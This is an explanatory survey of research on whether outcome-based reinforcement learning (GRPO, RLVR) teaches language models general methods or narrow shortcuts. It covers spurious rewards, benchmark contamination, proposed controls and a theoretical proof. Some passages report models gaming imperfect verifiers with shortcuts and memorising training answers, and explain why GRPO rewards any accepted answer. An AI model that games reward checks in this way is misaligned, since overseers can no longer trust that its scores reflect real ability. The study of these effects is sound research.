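# Does outcome-based reinforcement learning teach reusable strategies or narrow pattern matching?

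## What is outcome-based reinforcement learning, and what would count as a reusable strategy?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem several times, a program scores the final answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The model receives no worked solutions and no scores for its intermediate steps. Developers use the method mainly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

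Researchers disagree about what models learn from outcome-based reinforcement learning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate "fundamental and unresolved". A model that scores higher after training may have learned a general method, such as checking its own work, that will also help on unfamiliar problems. It may instead have become more consistent at things it could already do, or have picked up habits that help only on problems like those it trained on. All of these raise the score on a test that resembles the training set, so the score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

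### The training loop

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining on a large body of text sets those probabilities. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study begins.

Training then repeats a short cycle. The model receives a problem and writes several complete attempts, called rollouts. It picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the attempts differ. A rollout usually contains a chain of thought, which is the text the model writes before its final answer, followed by the answer. A program called a verifier compares the answer with a known solution or, if the answer is computer code, runs it against tests. The rollout earns an outcome reward, a score that depends only on the final result and is typically 1 for a correct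 answer and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters slightly, raising the probability of the tokens in the better rollouts and lowering it for those in the worse ones. The next cycle uses new rollouts from the updated model. When a program supplies the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

The alternative is a process reward, which scores the intermediate steps. Bista (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever a verifier exists, but they carry little information. If a 200-token solution ends in a wrong answer, for example, the reward does not identify the step that went wrong. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

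### One group in numbers

Many experiments on the question use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each rollout against the other rollouts on the same problem, much as a teacher might grade on a curve. The resulting score is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

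Suppose the model writes 8 rollouts and 3 are correct. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it, so a mistake that the model later fixed in a correct rollout gets +1.29, and sound early steps in a wrong one get −0.77. To restrain the update, the formula also caps how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

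Successes get more weight when they are rarer. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that, with two-valued rewards like these, a correct rollout's advantage equals the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts. That is √(5/3) ≈ 1.29 in the example, and √7 ≈ 2.65 if only one rollout in eight succeeds. (Some versions use the sample standard deviation, which divides by 7 instead of 8, so *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives +2.475 for the lone success and −0.354 for each failure.) The large weight helps if the model has found a good method for a hard problem, but does harm if the model guessed, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a derivation.

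If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) tries to ease this limitation by distributing attempts unevenly across problems. Outcome training can directly reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally. Each round of training changes which behaviors those are, and much of the dispute is about how far the model can move beyond its original behavior over many rounds.

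### Two simpler ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example solutions written by people or by another model. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* puts both methods and GRPO into a single formula, in which they differ in where the text comes from and how much weight each piece gets. In the group above, RFT would give each of the three correct rollouts a weight of 1 and each of the five wrong ones a weight of 0, while GRPO would give the wrong ones negative weight.

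The negative weight on wrong rollouts lets GRPO discourage faulty steps that also appear in correct ones. Suppose a faulty step occurs harmlessly in one of the three correct rollouts and also occurs in four of the five wrong ones. RFT trains the model to copy the step because it appears in a correct solution. Under GRPO, the step's total weight is 1.29 − 4 × 0.77, or about −1.8, so the step becomes less likely. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) derive the general rule that GRPO strengthens a feature of the text if it is more frequent among a problem's successes than among its failures, and weakens it if it is less frequent. They also tested the two methods on an artificial symbol-rewriting task where they could check every step against known rules. The model still made many invalid rewrites with RFT, but these stayed rare with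 GRPO. By the same rule, GRPO does not weaken a bad step that is as common in successes as in failures.

RFT is therefore a useful comparison in experiments, since it uses the same problems and answer checks. In *DeepSeekMath*'s test on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, RFT with rollouts from the continually updated model beat RFT with rollouts collected once at the start, and GRPO beat both. GRPO's reward in that test came from a second neural network trained to judge answers, so GRPO differed from RFT in more than how it treated failures.

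### Counting attempts with pass@k

A model's accuracy in a single attempt does not show what it could do with more tries. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. If training raises the single-attempt chance to 50%, single-attempt accuracy rises fiftyfold, but pass@256 rises only from about 92% to almost 100%. If the single-attempt chance is zero, the problem stays unsolved no matter how many attempts the model makes.

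The two measures can even move in opposite directions when averaged over a benchmark. If a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, its average pass@1 is 1% and its average pass@256 is 92%. If training then raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45% while average pass@256 falls to 50%. Researchers disagree about what such crossings show about a model's abilities.

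### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The question became prominent in January 2025, when *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by applying GRPO directly to the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning first. The team skipped fine-tuning because they thought human-written solutions might limit the model to human ways of working. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to placing the reasoning between designated tags, and did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

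On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, average single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A majority vote over several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. *Nature* published the work in September 2025, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quoted a researcher who called the model "quite influential" in the field.

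The rollouts also grew much longer, and the model began to go back over its own working. In one rollout from partway through training, it was squaring both sides of an equation with nested square roots when it stopped, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started to re-evaluate the problem step by step. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), reports that the number of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

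DeepSeek presented this as a model developing advanced strategies by itself, but two details in its own account make that less clear. At about step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum length of a rollout, and both length and accuracy then jumped. The late surge in "wait" therefore roughly coincides with a change in the training set-up, and longer texts contain more of most words anyway. The pretraining data also included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models and, by the team's description, a significant volume of reasoning traces, so the base model had probably been trained on a good deal of text in which a writer stops and reconsiders. We also can't tell from word counts whether such remarks improve the answers.

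### Strategies and shortcuts

A reusable strategy is a procedure that helps the model solve problems whose surface form or structure was absent from training. If a model writes "let me verify this" in every new subject but never catches an error, the habit doesn't qualify, because it transfers without helping. A shortcut is a rule that earns reward on the training problems but fails when an incidental feature of them changes.

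Self-checking can be a reusable strategy or a narrow pattern. A model that substitutes its solution back into the original equation has a check that works for any kind of equation. But if every answer in the training set happened to be a whole number, a model could learn to treat any fraction as a sign of error and start again. On the training problems, this would catch real mistakes and earn reward, and it would look like careful checking in the transcript. It would fail on problems whose correct answer is a fraction, such as 3/7.

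The same goes for constraint satisfaction, where a problem states conditions an answer must meet. Say the task is to order five talks so that one comes before another and a third is not last. Using each condition to rule out arrangements works equally well for nine talks, or for guests around a table. But if the training problems always listed the talks in nearly the right order, swapping two neighbours in the list would often earn the reward too. That shortcut would fail more often if the lists were shuffled.

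### Three positions

Some researchers hold that training builds new strategies. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that lets a model solve problems it previously couldn't by systematically combining abilities it already has. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on problems that chain two text-manipulating functions. The model improved on longer chains than any in its training, whereas RFT on the same problems brought little improvement on those longer chains.

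Other researchers think training sharpens the model, meaning that it makes solutions the base model could already produce more likely without adding new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Across several model families and subjects, they found that trained models score higher on pass@k when k is small, but their base models catch up and then overtake them as k grows. *DeepSeekMath* had reported a similar pattern a year earlier, with GRPO improving the accuracy of majority votes but not pass@k. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model is likely to produce but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

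The third view is that training teaches shortcuts. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) compares models on logical puzzles that require working out a general rule and are graded by an imperfect verifier. One model began using shortcuts after extended RLVR, while a counterpart without the extended training did not. This is unsurprising given the GRPO arithmetic, because any answer the verifier accepts gets a positive advantage whenever other attempts at the same problem fail.

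These positions conflict only if they are meant to describe training in general, since a single model can fit more than one of them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics problems. In mathematics, its pass@1 rose and its pass@1024 tended to fall below the base model's, as the sharpening view predicts. On BoxNet, a planning task the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

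Their explanation is that training shifts the model's preferences among strategies towards those that succeed on the training problems. The model then improves on other tasks that need a favoured strategy, solving problems it could barely solve before, and gets worse on tasks that need a strategy it now uses less. The rollouts fit this explanation. Over 240 questions, the trained model used an average of 2.66 distinct solution routes per question, against the base model's 3.24, yet 12.7% of its responses followed a route that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those routes were probably rare in the base model rather than new, since 16 attempts would miss a route that it takes 2% of the time in about 72% of cases.

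The three positions involve two separate questions, whether a strategy is new to the model and whether it is reusable. Suppose the base model substitutes its answer back into the equation in one attempt out of a hundred, and training makes this routine in every subject. This is sharpening, but it also spreads a reusable strategy. Conversely, a model could learn a procedure its base model never used and apply it only to problems of one length. The two questions therefore need different evidence: a pass@k comparison bears on whether a strategy is new, and a test on unfamiliar problems bears on whether it is reusable.

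In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model a function's code and an output, and asked for inputs that would produce that output. After RLVR, the model solved about 90% of problems like those in training, even when the functions were new to it. In 85% of its responses, it worked backwards from the function's structure, a strategy the researchers call derivation, instead of trying one input after another. On three harder versions of the task, it used derivation in less than half of its responses, and on the hardest, where input and output differed in length, its accuracy fell to 6%. The model had learned a sound method and was not exploiting a flaw in the verifier. The method was reusable on new functions, but the model relied more on brute-force guessing when the problems changed in other ways.

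## How can a test tell a reusable strategy from a copied pattern?

Most studies of outcome-based training report how much a model's score on a standard benchmark rose, but a higher score alone doesn't establish what the model learned. In 2025, one team raised a model's score by more than 20 points with rewards that carried no information about which answers were correct, and another found that the same model could fill in the rest of many of the benchmark's questions after reading only part of each.

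### Random and incorrect rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B under five different rewards, keeping everything else constant. Alibaba had already pretrained the model heavily on mathematics. The main test was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which the model scored 49.4% before the GRPO training.

| Reward | A rollout earned 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
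|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | its answer matched a common answer labelled as wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip came up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it put an answer in a box, as the prompt requested | 13.8 |

The coin flip is the hardest of these to explain. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, set out the relevant arithmetic. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the difference is

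(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

A perfect verifier gives a difference of 1. A verifier that guesses by coin flip has a and b both equal to 0.5, so the difference is 0 and GRPO does not, on average, favour correct rollouts.

The model's behavior before training seems to explain much of this. About 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although it couldn't run code and had to write out the supposed output itself. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share containing code to 95.6%. It made an existing behavior more common, and in this model that behavior was associated with higher accuracy.

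GRPO's cap on each update may explain this. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel out until the probability has moved about 20% from its value at the start of the update. Above the upper limit, the formula ignores upward pushes, so the downward ones bring the probability back down. Below the lower limit, it ignores downward pushes, and the probability rises again. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward correction can apply. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and mostly stays between them. Random rewards would therefore make tokens that were already very likely even more likely.

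In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues make this bias their main explanation. When they removed the cap, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance over 650 steps, although performance in individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

The gains also depended on the model. Random and incorrect rewards did little for Meta's Llama models or for OLMo, a family from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes lowered their scores. The OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards. However, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, so the effect isn't confined to Qwen.

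### Familiar questions

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's pretraining data contained the test questions, a problem known as contamination. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B the first 60% of every MATH-500 question and counted how often each model reproduced the rest word for word. Qwen did so for 54.6% of the questions and Llama for 3.8%. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions. On a newer benchmark, the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, neither model completed any question exactly.

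The effect of the spurious rewards also depended on the test's date. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions came out after the model, every reward except the one for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

To rule out contamination, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily on 300 held-out expressions. Random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. Exact matches on long decimals were so rare that the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. This makes the comparison less direct, because partial credit supplies more information than the usual 1 or 0.

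They also found that the Qwen base models scored much worse when the question was wrapped in the official chat template, the standard layout for a conversation. Much of the improvement during training only restored the performance the models already had without the template. If a study uses the lower score as its baseline, this recovery looks like learning.

### Noisy and weak rewards

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the "incorrect" answers from *Spurious Rewards* and found that about 16% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had missed an equivalent form. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on answers that really were wrong, it finished 9 points below a copy trained on correct ones and did no better than a copy rewarded for format. The model in the original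 incorrect-answer experiment may therefore have learned little more than how to present an answer.

Their correction doesn't apply to the coin flips, which used no answer labels. Zhu and Kang did test random answer keys, replacing each correct answer with a random whole number, and accuracy fell well below the base model's. But a random key differs from a coin flip because almost every rollout fails to match it, and a single accidental match in their groups of 16 gets a very large advantage of √15, or about 3.9.

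Contamination can't be the whole explanation for the coin-flip gains either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used freshly generated arithmetic problems and copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model saved at different points in its pretraining. A copy from the end of the main pretraining phase initially solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised its score by 79.5 points on average, and coin-flip rewards raised it by only 4.3. Another copy had been trained on 5 billion more tokens, from a mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text. It started at 13.5%, and coin-flip rewards raised its score by 26.8 points on average.

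Mao and colleagues then replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem. A slightly later copy of the model rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real held-out problems in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither set of runs contained problems or a reward that depended on the answer, so the model can't have learned arithmetic from them. It apparently became better at using arithmetic it already had. They acknowledge that the model may only have become more reliable at producing answers.

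Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards do less harm to a stronger model, because fewer of its rollouts are wrong answers that could be rewarded by luck. A model could then improve under random rewards without contamination. But when Mao and colleagues trained two copies of OLMo-2 on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, one copy gained 13.7 points on average and the other 2.9. The quality of the rollouts can't explain that difference. On all these accounts, the gain depends heavily on the state of the model before this training.

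In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on as few as eight problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's training reward rose for about 300 steps, by which point its accuracy had risen 29.7 points on MATH-500 and 10.5 points on a set of difficult science questions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its maximum reward after 55 steps, and gained 10.8 and 3.9 points on the same tests. According to an AI judge, Llama's reasoning also failed to support its correct mathematics answers more often than Qwen's did, which suggests that Llama was memorising the eight answers.

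They also replaced some of the correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but deteriorated at 50% on graph problems, which are rare in pretraining text. The Llama models deteriorated at 50% in mathematics and science. The Qwen models' tolerance of wrong labels therefore varied by subject, apparently depending on how much related text was in their pretraining data.

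MATH-500 is badly contaminated for Qwen, so the most useful evidence from Rahman and colleagues is an experiment on Llama. Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning, and another copy on the same problems with only the final solutions. The first copy then learned from eight problems and from majority-vote rewards, while the second did not. Pretraining on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematics made the gains larger and let the model learn even with 70% of the labels wrong. A method that seems to come from outcome rewards may therefore depend a good deal on the text the model was trained on earlier.

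### Six controls

To test what outcome training teaches, researchers need to know what the model had already seen, or they may mistake recall for reasoning. They can check for contamination by prompting the model with partial questions, write new problems, or use a model such as OLMo whose training data is public. New problems rule out remembered answers but not remembered methods, since Qwen's habit of writing Python would work just as well on a new problem. Researchers therefore also need the base model's results on every task in the test, with many attempts per problem.

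The training problems should let several strategies earn the reward, and the test problems should make those strategies behave differently. Otherwise, researchers may infer one strategy from a score that several would produce. For example, a single problem with a fractional answer would expose a model that treats every fraction as a sign of error. Pang and Wang's task of finding a function's input from its output also separates strategies, because working backwards and guessing look different in the transcript. Writing down the results each strategy would produce before running the test helps too, since almost any pattern of successes can be explained afterwards.

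Test problems also need a different structure from the training problems, or a narrow skill may look like a general one. Wu and colleagues avoided contamination in their arithmetic experiment, but the training and test expressions had the same number of steps. The experiment shows that correct rewards teach something on uncontaminated problems, but not whether the improvement would carry over to longer ones. Researchers have more control over structure in artificial tasks, such as the string functions of Yuan and colleagues or the symbol rewriting of Abdulsalam and colleagues.

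Practice alone can raise a score, so a test should also train a second copy of the model by RFT on the same problems, with the same number of rollouts. If that copy improves as much, the gain doesn't depend on anything specific to reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions is a less exact comparison, because those solutions may contain methods the base model never used. Gupta and Joshi also recommend runs with random and format rewards. These runs would have been a useful warning in the Qwen experiment, where correct rewards beat rewards assigned by coin flip by only 7.7 points.

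Results from one model may reflect that model's history. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen. A single run's result may also be luck, because the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, can determine the outcome. In the OLMo-2 experiment where coin flips added 26.8 points on average, four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5% and accounted for most of the gain. If half of all runs improve this much, a single run misses the effect half the time, and three runs all miss it one time in eight. Reporting only the best run, on the other hand, overstates the effect.

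The last control is to change the supposed strategy directly, because a habit that accompanies success may not cause it. Shao and colleagues did this by making models begin their answers with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 64.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but fell from 36.8% to 15.2% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. When they also withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, format rewards stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewards for incorrect answers still raised its MATH-500 score by as much as before, so the Python habit explains only some of the gains.

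Researchers can also intervene on the network itself. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) took a Qwen model trained with spurious rewards and could strengthen or weaken its performance on contaminated questions by adjusting selected neurons. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activity, gives weaker evidence because the network may not use the information the probe finds.

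### An illustration with small Sudoku puzzles

The following design is an illustration rather than a published experiment. It uses 4×4 Sudoku, in which every row, column and 2×2 block must contain the digits 1 to 4. A model trains with GRPO on several thousand puzzles, each with exactly one solution, and earns 1 for a correct completed grid and 0 otherwise. One puzzle might look like this, with dots for blanks:

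```
1 2 3 4
3 . . .
4 . . 1
. . . .
```

A constraint solver would rule out digits for each blank until only one remained. The second cell of the second row must be 4, for example, because its block already contains 1, 2 and 3. Repeating this gives the rows 1234, 3412, 4321 and 2143.

Because only 288 completed 4×4 grids exist, a model could also memorise them all and return the one that fits the clues. It would earn full reward, and testing it on new puzzles from the same generator wouldn't reveal this shortcut, because their solutions come from the same 288 grids.

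The third possibility is a sharpened base model. To predict how a sharpened model would behave, the researchers give the base model 256 attempts at each test problem before training.

After training, the model faces five changes to the task:

- **Renamed symbols.** Four unrelated words replace the digits.
- **A diagonal rule.** Both long diagonals must also contain every digit. The researchers delete the 4 and the 1 from the third row of the puzzle above. The five remaining clues fit six ordinary Sudoku grids, of which only one obeys the new rule.
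- **Graph colouring.** Each cell becomes a numbered point, and a line joins any two points whose cells share a row, column or block. The model must give each of the 16 points one of four colours so that none of the 56 lines joins two points of the same colour. The clues become fixed colours, and shuffled numbering hides the grid.
- **An unsolvable grid.** The researchers add a 2 as a clue in the third cell of the second row. No two clues clash, but the cell to the right of the 2 must now be 1, and its column already contains a 1. The prompt allows "no solution" as an answer.
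- **A planted error.** The same 2 appears in a half-finished grid, this time as an earlier solver's entry. The prompt marks the original clues and warns that other entries may be wrong.

| Test | Constraint solver | Sharpened base model | Shortcut user with memorised grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed symbols | Solves them about as often as digit puzzles | Improves on puzzles the base model sometimes solved | Fails, unless it translates the words back into digits |
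| Diagonal rule | Finds the one valid grid | Applies the rule if the base model sometimes did | Gives an ordinary solution, which is right about one time in six |
| Graph colouring | Finds a valid colouring, perhaps with more slips | Gains little if the base model never solved such problems | Guesses, and often gives joined points the same colour |
| Unsolvable grid | Finds the clash and answers "no solution" | Fills in the grid unless the base model sometimes noticed the clash | Returns a familiar grid that changes a clue |
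| Planted error | Replaces the 2 with a 1 and finishes the grid | Repairs the grid if the base model sometimes did | Returns the memorised grid that fits the clues, without locating the error |

Two of these columns can match. If the base model occasionally solved puzzles by elimination and training made it do so routinely, the sharpened model would behave like the constraint solver.

No single result would be conclusive. A model could pass the renamed-symbols test by translating the words into digits and then using its memorised grids. Under the diagonal rule, an ordinary solution has a one-in-six chance of being right, so one correct answer means little, but ten correct answers to ten such puzzles would happen by luck only about once in 60 million tries. Graph colouring is a textbook topic, so a model might succeed with a method it learned in pretraining rather than from the Sudoku puzzles.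 Comparing its score with the base model's would help to reveal this.

A model might answer "no solution" to any unfamiliar-looking grid, so the test also needs solvable grids with the same number of clues and the same prompt. Failure would be ambiguous too, because training rewarded only completed grids and a model that detected the clash might fill in the grid anyway. In the planted-error test, a correct final grid doesn't show that the model found the mistake, because the model could have ignored the earlier entries and started again. The prompt should therefore require the model to identify the wrong entry.

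A model can also fail because it carries out a sound strategy badly. The puzzle above has nine blanks. If the model fills each one correctly 98% of the time, it completes the grid in about 83% of attempts (0.98^9). Suppose that in the colouring version, keeping track of 56 lines lowers its accuracy to 90% per point. It then succeeds only about 39% of the time (0.9^9), although its method hasn't changed. Testing the model on problems with a single blank would measure its accuracy on individual steps and show whether such slips account for the lower score.

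Wrong answers can also show whether a model relied on memorised grids. Under the diagonal rule, a careless solver would break rows, columns, blocks and diagonals more or less at random. A model that relied on memorised grids would produce valid ordinary Sudoku grids that break only the diagonal rule.

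## Why might a reward for the final answer alone produce a general method?

GRPO rewards a pointless detour in a correct solution as much as the step that solved the problem, because an outcome reward doesn't identify which step helped. Training may still separate the two by comparing several rollouts on each of thousands of problems. Among theorists who have worked out when this should happen, some find that training produces a general method, and others find that it only changes how often the model uses methods it already has.

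### How GRPO credits a feature

A feature here is anything that a rollout either contains or lacks, such as substituting the answer back into the equation. Suppose a model writes G rollouts on a problem and n of them succeed. The feature occurs in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. The mean reward is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G − n))/G, so the advantages are

success: √((G − n)/n)  failure: −√(n/(G − n))

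The total push on the feature is the sum of the advantages of the rollouts that contain it:

k⁺√((G − n)/n) − k⁻√(n/(G − n)) = √(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

The square root on the right is always positive, so the direction depends on the bracket, which is the share of successes that have the feature minus the share of failures that have it.

With G = 8 and n = 3 again, a useful step that occurs in two successes and one failure gets 2/3 − 1/5 = +0.47, so GRPO strengthens it. The faulty step from the earlier comparison with RFT, which occurred in one success and four failures, gets 1/3 − 4/5 = −0.47, so GRPO weakens it.

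That comparison makes RFT look worse than it is. The faulty step occurs in five of the eight rollouts but in only one of the three successes, so a model that imitated the successes would take the step less often than before. Abdulsalam and colleagues prove that, with unlimited rollouts and very small updates, RFT moves a model in the same direction as reinforcement learning on a right-or-wrong reward. In practice, RFT trains repeatedly on a limited number of accepted rollouts, including any faulty steps in them. The proof also leaves out GRPO's cap on updates, its penalty for drift and its scaling of individual tokens.

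The formula reinforces whatever is associated with correct answers, whether or not it causes them. If a model tends to write "let me double-check" in the same rollouts where it handles minus signs carefully, GRPO makes both more likely. Chance associations should mostly cancel out over many problems, but a useless phrase that regularly accompanies success will keep becoming more likely.

Rollouts that begin the same way provide some extra information. Suppose four of the eight rollouts share an opening line and include all three successes. The average reward after that opening is 3/4, compared with 0 for the other four rollouts. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that GRPO is equivalent to an algorithm that scores each shared opening by this average, which in effect estimates how promising a step is from several continuations. But once a rollout's wording differs from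 all the others, the algorithm scores its remaining steps only by that rollout's final result.

### When correct answers favour correct reasoning

Outcome training can favour sound reasoning only if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Base models write many faulty or incomplete chains of thought that happen to end in the right answer, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) develops a theory of GRPO that addresses this problem.

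We can use the feature formula to estimate how much these coincidences matter. Suppose 40% of rollouts reason soundly and reach the correct answer 90% of the time, while the rest reach it 10% of the time. Sound reasoning then makes up 86% of the successes and 7% of the failures, a difference of +0.79. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and unsound rollouts are right half the time, the difference falls to +0.43. Training still favours sound reasoning, but it also often rewards the model for guessing.

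*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives similar conditions from information theory for a model that writes out its thoughts before predicting an outcome. If the model predicts accurately, the input alone doesn't reveal the outcome, and the outcome depends closely on the reasoning steps, then the thoughts must contain information about which steps are valid. The model doesn't need to track the steps if the input contains a shortcut or if bad steps often lead to good outcomes.

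### Following a chain of links

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove that outcome rewards can produce a general method on one simple task. The input lists the links of two separate chains in any order, followed by a starting point. The model must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. For example:

```
5→4   3→8   2→5   1→6   7→2   8→1     start: 7
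```

The chains are 7→2→5→4 and 3→8→1→6, so the answer is 4. The model writes one number at a time, and the rollout stops when it writes the last number of either chain. The model gets a reward of 1 if that number is 4 and 0 otherwise. The direct method is to follow the links from 7 and write 2, 5, 4.

A model can't reliably solve long versions of the task in a single step. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes the text through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes, so it can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however long the chain is. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of layers, a transformer that answers immediately can't be fully accurate on some versions of the task. The proof relies on a widely believed conjecture about the limits of such computations. Writing intermediate points removes the limit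 because each new token gives the network another pass through its layers.

An indirect method can also earn nearly full reward if rollouts can be any length. The researchers construct a one-layer model that usually steps backwards along its chain, sometimes steps forwards, and almost never crosses to the other chain. It keeps stepping until it reaches the correct end.

The main theorem is that training still finds the direct method if enough of the training problems are easy, meaning that they start within a fixed number of links of the end. Let c be the share of easy problems and n the number of points in each chain. After a training time of at most a constant times n²/(cε²), every step the model takes is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds from any starting point, including points farther from the end than any in training.

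The theorem covers single steps, and the chance of a mistake grows with the length of the path. With ε = 0.01, the model follows ten links without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a hundred links only 37% of the time. Reaching 90% on a hundred links requires ε = 0.001, which makes the bound on training time a hundred times larger.

Without easy problems, learning becomes infeasible. If every starting point is at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behavior barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

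An untrained model often jumps to an unrelated point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end, so its earlier steps no longer affect the reward. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model jumps on half of its steps and moves forward on the rest. From three links away, it completes the path without a jump 12.5% of the time and is right half the time otherwise, for an accuracy of 56.25%. If it jumps on 49% of steps instead, accuracy rises to 56.63%. From twenty links away, accuracy starts at 50.00005% and the same improvement adds only about 0.00002 percentage points, so the reward is practically a coin flip. Easy problems let the model learn to step forward, and because it uses the same step everywhere, it improves on long paths too.

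### What the proof assumes

The proof covers a one-layer network with a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the text the network uses. Training changes only the attention and follows the exact average gradient, with no noise from sampling rollouts. The model can write only points in the chains, and never the same point twice in a row. Before training, it is more likely to step forwards than backwards by a fixed margin, and it has a real chance of switching chains. The main theorem also excludes training problems of intermediate difficulty, but Ran-Milo and colleagues think this exclusion is only a side effect of their proof method.

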